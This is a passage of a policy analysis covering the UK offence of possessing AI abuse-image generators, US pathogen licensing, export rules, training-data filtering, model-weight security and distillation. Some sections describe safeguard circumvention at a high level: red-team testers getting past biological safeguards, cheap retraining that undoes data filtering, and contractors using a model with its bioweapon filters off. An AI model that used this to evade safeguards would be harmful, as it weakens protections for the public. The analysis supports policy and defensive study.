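| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late July 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

An adult can consent to an intimate image, so a tool that makes such images may have lawful users, whereas no one can lawfully use a child abuse generator for its purpose. That explains the possession offence and the longer sentence, but not why section 46A lacks a reasonable-person test, which would have helped in cases like the hobbyist's.

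Developers of general models have worried about liability for what offenders do with their products. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models specifically for abuse imagery. But the act contains no exemption for developers, and the factsheet does not bind courts. A company that releases a general image model is safe because the offence covers only models "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. A small developer of models for adult pornography is at greater risk. If such a model often depicts people who look under 18, the developer has no defence that it took reasonable steps to prevent this, and would have to argue about the model's purpose.

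### Defences and the burden of proof

| Defence | Charges it answers | What the defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested receipt | Possession | Nobody requested the generator for them, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time |
| Ignorance | Possession, supply, offering to supply | They did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect |
| Fighting crime | All | They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world |
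| Intelligence work | All | They belonged to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ and acted for its functions |
| Regulation | All | They worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, and acted for its online safety functions |

A person accused of making or adapting a generator cannot use ignorance as a defence. This rule is less harsh than it looks, because the prosecution would presumably have to show what the maker intended before it could prove that the generator was made to produce abuse images.

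The two defences for innocent holders do not fully cover someone who requests a file in good faith and later discovers what it is. This person can prove ignorance only for the time before the discovery, and the allowance of a reasonable time to get rid of a file applies only to files the holder did not request. On a strict reading, the act requires this person to delete the file at once.

Section 46A has no specific defence for researchers or journalists. The same act makes it an offence in Scotland to possess a manual on abusing children, but the accused has a defence if they can prove a "legitimate reason" for having it. Section 46A doesn't include that defence, so an academic who studies these models would have to show that the work served to prevent or investigate crime.

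In English law, a defendant who must "prove" something has to show that it is more likely than not. If jurors think the holder of a generator was just as likely to be ignorant as not, they must convict, though that much doubt would ordinarily lead to an acquittal. The objection is that this weakens the presumption of innocence. It is especially strong for AI models because nobody can tell what a model is for by reading its weights. A person who downloads dozens of vaguely named image models may struggle to prove that nothing about one of them was suspicious.

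The government can reply that the prosecution still has to prove possession and the model's purpose beyond reasonable doubt, and that the holder knows best why the file was there. The older offence of possessing an abuse photograph puts a similar burden on defendants. Courts can also sometimes soften the rule. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case, most of the law lords thought human rights law allowed them to read "prove" as requiring a defendant only to raise some evidence of ignorance, leaving the prosecution to disprove that ignorance. But in 2004 the law lords upheld the full burden for a defence to a drink-driving charge, so it is hard to predict what a court would do with section 46A.

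The lighter burden would be fairer here and would probably prevent few deserved convictions. People who buy or seek out these models need some way of knowing what the models do, and the messages, descriptions or payments involved would usually help the prosecution show that they knew.

### Platforms and company officers

Section 46B protects internet service providers, which it defines to include providers of any service available over the internet. A public library of models to which users upload files would qualify, and a broadband company would too. The broadband company commits no offence by carrying a generator across its network as long as it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its contents. The protection also covers temporary copies that a network makes to pass files along.

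A platform that stores uploads is protected only if it did not know, when the user provided the file, that the file was or contained a generator, and if it promptly removes the file or disables access to it once it knows. The protection does not apply if the user was acting under the platform's authority or control.

The law therefore treats the platform more generously than an individual. A suspicious file name could give a person who downloads the model "cause to suspect", which defeats the defence of ignorance, but the platform loses its protection only if it has actual knowledge. A practical argument for the difference is that a site with millions of uploads cannot examine each one. However, the difference also gives a platform some reason not to look closely, at least for this offence.

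The act leaves several points open. It does not define "promptly" or specify whether an unverified complaint amounts to knowledge. The protection covers "storing" a user's information, but some platforms also run uploaded models so that visitors can generate images on the site. A court could decide that the protection for storage does not extend to running a model, which may count as supplying a service. The act also states that a protected provider "does not commit an offence", without specifying who has to prove that the conditions are met.

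If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, section 46C makes that person guilty too. The same rule applies to partners and the managers of unincorporated groups. Carelessness alone is not enough, because connivance means knowing about the wrongdoing and letting it continue. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains that section 250 of the act also makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

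### Whether the offence is in force

Under section 255 of the act, the offence for England and Wales starts on a day that the Secretary of State sets by regulations. The Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set the dates for their own versions. The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in May that the act would take effect on 29 June 2026, but another firm, DWF, noted in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only some provisions would.

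The first set of regulations brought the nudification offence into force on 29 June but left out section 72, the possession offence, which the official text still marked as "prospective" in late July. The Home Office's October guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers only the nudification offence. The possession offence was therefore probably still not in force in early December, and there is no record yet of how police or courts will apply it.

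Once the offence comes into force, it will apply to people who obtained a generator earlier and still have it, unless the regulations make an exception, because possession continues for as long as someone keeps the file.

### The evidence for the law

Most of the government's figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, which the factsheet describes as an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so high because analysts had found only 13 the year before, according to the National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers*. The increase is still large, and it came as AI video became much more realistic.

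The trend in still images was less clear at first. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced in November 2025 that reports had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. These figures count web pages, and the number of AI images and videos on those pages fell from 6,459 to 5,560. But the material became more severe, with the worst category rising from 41% to 56% of the total and images of children under three rising from 5 to 92. In October 2026, the IWF reported that it had found more AI abuse images in the first half of that year than in all of 2025.

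These figures measure images, which were already illegal. They show that the harm is growing, but not how much of it depends on specially adapted models or how often police had found a model and been unable to charge anyone. The most direct evidence is a single web page the IWF found that linked to models adapted to depict 128 named victims of past abuse. Such a model can produce unlimited new images of a real person, so deleting existing images does not end the harm to the victim. This is a stronger reason for banning possession than any of the totals.

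The argument is weaker for a model that depicts no identifiable child. The government says that AI imagery makes abuse seem normal and that its volume could make it harder for investigators to identify real victims. The second claim is plausible, because an investigator may have to work out whether the child in a realistic picture exists. The first is harder to establish, and the factsheet offers no evidence for it. Offenders also use AI images of real children for blackmail. The National Crime Agency describes a gang that took pupils' pictures from a British school's website, made more than 100 sexual images of them and demanded money from the school. But its account does not indicate whether the gang used an adapted model or a general one, and section 46A would not cover a general one.

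Finding the models may also be difficult. The act lets border officers scan a traveller's phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect the traveller of carrying abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and looks for matches with images that police already hold, so it would not detect a generator on a device with no known images. Police will probably find most generators while investigating other offences, so prosecutors would more often add the new charge to an existing case than start a case with it.

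### Permission to test models

Under the ban on abuse images, a developer that tested whether its model could produce them risked committing a crime if the model did. In its November announcement, the government said this prevented developers from testing at all, so authorities could respond only after offenders had made and shared the images.

On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence", which Parliament included in the act. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the defence covers child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The factsheet adds that ministers can let such organisations possess abuse image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as learning what the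 models can do and preventing future crime.

According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the relevant offences do not apply to authorised testers while they carry out the testing. The act sets out that principle and leaves the choice of testers, and the technical conditions they must meet, to administrative arrangements. The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the wellbeing of the people who do the testing.

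Officials can change technical conditions more quickly this way than through a new law, but they gain wide discretion over who may study these models. If charged, an independent researcher whom ministers have not designated would have to prove the crime-prevention defence in court. A large developer can obtain permission more easily than a small one. The power allows testing but does not require it, so a company that does not want to know what its model can produce does not have to apply for permission.

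The permission still makes the possession offence easier to defend, because without it the law would have kept adapted models from some of the people trying to stop them. Governments license laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens in a similar way, with a general ban and named exceptions for those who can show a good reason and adequate security.

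## Biological AI models and the licensing of dangerous pathogens

The United States has licensed the possession of dangerous pathogens since 2003. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture decide who may keep germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops.

### How the select agent programme works

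The programme starts with a list of "select agents", which includes the Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax and the toxin ricin. Officials put the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse in Tier 1 and require stronger security for them. The CDC's rules, published online in the government's eCFR as *Select Agents and Toxins*, exempt small quantities of listed toxins and allow a laboratory to ask officials to exempt a weakened strain.

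Unless exempt, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration. Applicants tell officials which agents they want, where they will keep them, who will handle them and what the work involves. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one site.

The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access to the pathogens and repeats the check at least every three years. The law bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, members of terrorist organisations and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, among others. It also bars nationals of countries the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

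A registered laboratory must write a security plan for its own site, practise it every year, and keep an inventory that records who moved each stored agent and when. For Tier 1 agents, it needs at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to reach the site within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they arrived. (BIS used the same 15-minute response time in its 2025 security standards for model weights.) Officials must approve each transfer in advance, and the recipient must tell them if a package is more than 48 hours late.

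Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program can arrive without warning. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and ended the year with 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. It barred 18 people because of the FBI's checks. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, a category that includes staff exposures. None of the releases made anyone ill.

Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the possession was knowing, whereas the UK offence of possessing an abuse image generator requires the holder to prove ignorance. The maximum is ten years for people legally barred from access to select agents, and for anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.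 This last offence also covers dangerous agents that officials have not yet listed.

### What carries over to a file

The programme has so few holders that officials can make almost one inspection per organisation each year. It also deals with physical samples. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample, much as a file can be copied, but a thief has to carry the sample out of a guarded room and needs equipment and skill to use it.

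The programme controls these samples but not information about them. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids*, the rules do not cover select agent sequence information. A similar licence for AI models would therefore extend control from materials to information.

| Duty | Closed model kept by its developer | Weights that anyone can download |
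|---|---|---|
| Registration and background checks | Workable while few companies hold such models | Officials cannot know who has a copy |
| Security plan | Workable, with more emphasis on networks than on doors | No use, since the file is already public |
| Inventory | Weak, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original | None |
| Approval of transfers | Workable when the developer sends the weights deliberately | None |
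| Inspection | Workable at known data centres | Requires searching private computers |
| Criminal penalties | Workable | Possible, but police would find few holders |

Most of the programme could therefore apply to closed models, but only the criminal penalties would have much effect on published models, and these penalties would be hard to enforce. The programme's slowness would also be a problem. In 2024 it approved one application it had received in 2019, while AI developers release new models every few months.

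### Models with expert-level biological knowledge

Two kinds of AI model worry biosecurity specialists. General-purpose language models can explain and help plan laboratory work. Specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, can design new sequences or predict the effects of changing existing ones.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, by the lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed that their advanced language models showed biological expertise that often exceeded that of human experts. The lawyers thought in December 2025 that leading models probably still lacked critical skills for making weapons, but might soon acquire them. A model that answers questions better than an expert may still be unable to help a beginner succeed in a laboratory,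 where much depends on practical skill.

A language model trained to refuse dangerous biological requests may also refuse legitimate ones from vaccine researchers. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle such requests, recommends three levels of access. Developers would remove the most dangerous material from the training data and have the model refuse questions about it from almost everyone. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could ask about a second category, and anyone could ask about the rest. Restrictions on the most dangerous select agents could remain even for verified scientists.

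Some vetting of this kind already exists, for example for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. But *BioTIER* says that nobody has systematically used institutional affiliation checks for AI biosecurity, although neighbouring fields have them. Private vetting also gives applicants fewer rights. A company can reject a scientist without offering any appeal, whereas the select agent programme gives a rejected laboratory 30 days to appeal and a rejected individual 180.

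Specialised biological models cannot be trained to refuse requests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they cannot recognise a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model, through controls on who can use it, what data it is trained on and what other software or laboratory equipment it can operate.

### Export rules and safety testing

Before releasing a language model, developers ask specialists to test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists give it multi-step tasks, ask it short questions and hold long conversations with it, then record what it revealed and how easily they got past its safeguards. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue that this testing can violate the export rules meant to stop the spread of such weapons.

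The EAR cover unpublished information needed to develop, produce or use certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes and the technical data about them.

Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so the deemed export rule can apply when American testers share results with them inside the United States. A testing protocol, a report on a model's weaknesses, or a prompt that draws out controlled information can each count as an export.

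| Information shared with a foreign tester | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Information that meets the rules' tests for public availability | No licence | No authorisation |
| Unpublished information, shared with a national of an Australia Group country | Often no licence | Authorisation needed |
| Unpublished information, shared with another foreign national | Usually a licence, with some exceptions | Authorisation needed |

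The Australia Group's 43 members, which include most Western allies, coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. Membership helps allies much less under the ITAR, whose exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents.

A licence can take a month or more, but developers want to finish testing within weeks, so they have to choose between delaying the release, excluding foreign experts and risking penalties. Another EAR rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world from providing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that genuine safety testing falls outside this rule, but fear that some researchers will avoid the work until BIS confirms this.

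They propose that BIS and the State Department first publish guidance confirming that genuine safety testing serves national security, and guarantee response times for licence applications. They also want a licence exception under the EAR and a matching ITAR exemption, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without applying for a licence each time. The government could limit the exemption to specialists from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records of each evaluation and regular audits. The same relief would cover tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers.

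The evidence that the rules have weakened testing is limited. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", but the three lawyers do not identify a test that a company cancelled or cut short. Both agencies can issue licences that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people, which would help a developer with a stable team more than one that needs a new specialist at short notice.

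Even so, the proposed exemption seems justified. Its conditions would preserve most of the control over who receives the information. The British government accepted a similar argument when it let authorised testers check image models for abuse material. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep developers liable for controlled information that a released model gives to foreigners, because that liability gives companies a reason to test.

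### When an answer is controlled technology

That liability depends on whether a model's answer can itself be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it can under existing law. The EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by what it enables someone to do, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software don't settle the question, because they concern customers who receive no technology.

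The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested public models from four American developers on several categories of military equipment. In at least one category, every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control, even though the institute did not try to get past the models' safeguards. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. It also has not disclosed the categories, so the test provides no specific evidence about biology.

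A user in China who asks an American model for controlled information is the recipient of the export. Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

The exclusion for published information covers many answers, since models often repeat what is already public. It may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into something new. Making a model available to everyone also does not make its answers published, because the company sends each answer to only one person.

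Developers would find it very difficult to check each answer against these rules. They would have to know the user's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent, and judge whether the information was already public, which can take an expert hours. Blocking every subject the rules cover would make a model much less useful to engineers and scientists. Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and consider whether foreign models give the same answers.

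For biology, officials could begin by restricting information about a short list of agents, much as the select agent programme does. Unlike the June 2026 order, such a rule would block particular answers and leave the rest of the model available.

Developers also have to consider foreign employees, who may use unreleased models that are stronger and have fewer safeguards than public ones. Universities and defence companies already handle this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, training, access limits and logs. AI companies could do the same without excluding foreign staff.

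### Controlling the training data

A government could instead restrict the data that models learn dangerous skills from. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that computing power and code are widely available, while new biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

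Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At level 1, providers would manage access, keep logs and limit how fast users could download data. Users would have to prove their identity at level 2 and get approval for a particular use at level 3. Level 4, for data on how pathogens could become more dangerous to people, would add advance screening.

For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists run their programs on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, the system would also stop scientists from removing the weights of any model they trained there. These environments have not yet handled large AI training runs, which need far more computing power.

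Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists, and anyone could appeal to a neutral body. Officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

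The deadlines and appeals would matter in court because scientists read and discuss data, which gives them a stronger free-speech claim than people who distribute weights have. The plan assumes that models need detailed experimental results to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if such models proved capable enough. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, since scientists can share open data across borders instantly.

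### How well exclusion holds

Some developers have voluntarily left sensitive data out of training. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes its training on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the paired chemical letters of the genetic code. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the developers say they excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. Evo 2 is fully open, so the developers could not have relied on vetting users. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, the model produced only random DNA when researchers prompted it for viruses that infect humans.

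Further training can undo at least some of the effect of this exclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses that its developers had left out, and its predictions about such viruses improved. But nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the full data, so the study could not measure how much of the lost ability had returned.

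Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viruses. Excluding the viral data reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In one test, the filtered models' viral predictions improved only 36% as much from the smallest model to the largest as the unfiltered models' did, while their other predictions improved 99% as much.

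Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing data and restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovery cost more for larger models, but the largest one tested was far smaller than a leading language model.

Filtering a language model's training data has proved a more durable safeguard than refusal training. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained on filtered data, withstood more hostile retraining than earlier studies had tried. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless estimate that undoing such filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model would cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

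Given these results, exclusion is a reasonable precaution against casual misuse, but it is not a good reason to treat an open-weight biological model as permanently safe. The protein study measured predictions on a computer and did not test whether anyone could make a working pathogen. Its retraining data came from a public database, which the proposed data levels would not restrict because they cover only newly created data. The levels would be more useful against abilities that depend on experiments nobody has done yet. Someone who restored a model's abilities would still need a laboratory and biological material, which the law on possessing pathogens already covers.

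## How controls are enforced against theft, distillation and rented computing

An export licence restrains a company that holds a model and is willing to ask permission before sending it abroad. But a foreign government or company can gain much the same ability without a licence by stealing the weights, training its own model on answers bought from another (distillation), or renting advanced chips in another country to train a model from scratch. Export officials had the strongest tools against renting because they already controlled the chips. Developers do most of the enforcement against theft and distillation.

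### Theft of weights

In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared with approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. Both leaks seem to have come from people the developers had allowed to have a copy.

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out how developers could protect model weights from theft. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from flaws in outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a matching security level (SL) for each.

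| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products and limits on who can see sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a log of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
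| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, which can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority | Weights stored on a network cut off from the outside world; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The limit on outgoing data at SL4 resembles the cap on connections in BIS's 2025 security standards.

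In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

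Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company's most powerful models have "ASL-3" protections, a level on Anthropic's own scale. The company hopes and expects these to keep the weights highly protected against most attackers, but cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, the central feature of SL5, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although the prototype did not focus on physical security to match.

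Anthropic's 2026 safety policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This does not show that Anthropic has reached that level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but stressed that the companies do not publish this information.

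If that estimate is about right, most developers cannot yet reliably keep out the attackers that export controls are chiefly meant to stop. SL3 security prepares a company for criminals and its own employees, but the intelligence services of China and Russia belong to the two higher classes of attacker. Requiring a licence to send weights to Beijing mainly restrains honest exporters if Beijing can break into the network where the weights are stored.

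RAND's classes also assume that skilled operations need skilled people, and AI is weakening that link. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns against many victims run by a lone activist, by criminals seeking money and by a state spy. Anthropic believes each would have needed many experienced operators a year earlier, and it no longer treats an attack's sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind it. A developer that chose SL3 because it expected only criminals may therefore face criminals who can carry out attacks that SL4 was designed to stop.

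Insiders can misuse a model without taking its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the safeguards that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Even perfect security for the weights would not have prevented the misuse, because nobody took them.

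Research methods are even harder to guard than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Copying terabytes of weights takes time and a fast connection, but an engineer can pass on some of these insights in a short conversation, or a visitor can read them off a screen.

Governments require little of this security by law. BIS's 2025 standards covered only weights stored abroad, and BIS removed them with the rest of the weight control in November. California makes the largest developers publish how they protect unreleased weights but does not set a level they must reach. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to provide adequate cybersecurity. None of these rules mentions SL4 or SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published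 in May 2026, offers a first version of detailed requirements for the highest level, which legislators could make binding.

### What American developers say about distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers also commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, through accounts opened under false names.

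OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of the problem in 2026. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which does not offer its models in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers.

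| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |

According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The company also accused Zhipu of collecting Claude's reasoning through 273 accounts over ten days. Most of these campaigns targeted the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before it answers, which teaches a student model more than the answer alone.

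The report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single individual. If the report is right, the practice sent sensitive Chinese data to an American company.

Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular laboratories with high confidence and has published counts, dates and descriptions of selected cases. It relies largely on its own account records for these attributions and has a commercial interest in the result. American officials broadly agreed with Anthropic in their September joint advisory.

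The counts do not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. A laboratory may throw away most of what it collects, and some of the forwarded requests may have served only to answer customers. Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. The safeguards do not carry over to the student model, so distillation matters to the public as well as to the competing companies.

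A compute threshold would barely register any of this. Suppose that the 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each. Together they would come to about 3 × 10^11 tokens. To train a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on all of them would take:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) = 9 × 10^22

If the same model had first trained on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the distillation would add only 1% to its training compute.

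### Technical defences

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises measures that Anthropic announced in October. The company limited customers' ability to alter the record of a conversation, stopped its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones, and built a system to detect bulk extraction. Anthropic also lowers the usage limits of suspicious accounts, bans some of them, and charges for certain malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. It said these steps had cut the reasoning an outsider could extract by 90% to 99%.

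Enforcement also burdens honest customers. Anthropic warned that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, might need adjusting. According to Zhou's summary, the detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it examines. If that rate applied to accounts, a service with a million innocent customers could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them.

A laboratory shut out of one company's model can also collect answers from a less protected one, so Anthropic asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene soon. That may be true for companies able to give up revenue and engineers' time to fight distillation, but smaller developers have less capacity to do so, and their models' answers may still be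 worth copying.

### Why export law fits distillation badly

If the government treated the answers used in distillation as a controlled export, Anthropic would be the exporter and Alibaba the recipient. The government could therefore penalize Anthropic, even though the company had been deceived by the false names.

A model's answers are also poorly suited to export control. The customer pays for a service and receives text, most of it about programming or other ordinary subjects that need no licence. No single answer contains the model's abilities, which a laboratory can obtain only by training on millions of answers. A rule covering access to the whole model, like the June order, would restrict foreign customers who do not intend to train a model.

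LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks that distillation as the developers describe it is very unlikely to support a claim for theft of trade secrets under current law. Distillation usually breaks a developer's terms of service, but treating every such breach as theft would leave trade-secret theft without a sensible limit. LawAI thinks the laboratories' use of false identities and ways around access limits could better support a civil or criminal claim for computer fraud.

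That argument separates a deceptive campaign from a researcher who openly buys answers and trains a small model on them. But most of the people responsible are in China, where American courts have little power over them. A developer can close their accounts faster than a prosecutor could bring a case. The government could also punish the company through the sanctions and Entity List designations that officials threatened in July.

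### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American AI chips legally for several years, but they appeared able to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. A company that rents a chip sends its data and program over a network and gets back a trained model, while the chip stays in the data centre.

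BIS's interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

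Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's power. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

According to the National Law Review, either 95 servers with eight H100s each or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule had let companies ship each customer up to 26.9 million units of computing power a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold.

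The threshold is low compared with the computing needed to train a leading model. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The largest Chinese training runs have taken an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take these chips about two years. But the distillation training in the earlier example, at 9 × 10^22 operations, would take them three and a half days. A laboratory could do that training on rented chips while staying well below the limit.

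### Linked sites and customers' customers

A provider cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they operate as a single pooled resource.

The rule also applies when the customer named on the contract is in an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. For example, a data centre in Portugal might rent 500 H100s to the Lisbon subsidiary of a Chinese company and another 300 to a Dubai firm training a model for a client in Shanghai. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million.

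Whether a supplier would need a licence to send this centre more chips depends on whether BIS counts the two customers together or separately. Holland & Knight's summary describes the threshold as the amount provided to restricted "companies" in general, which suggests counting them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount provided to "a" restricted company and advises data centres to track each group of customers. On that reading, neither customer reaches the threshold. A cautious supplier would count them together until BIS clarifies the rule.

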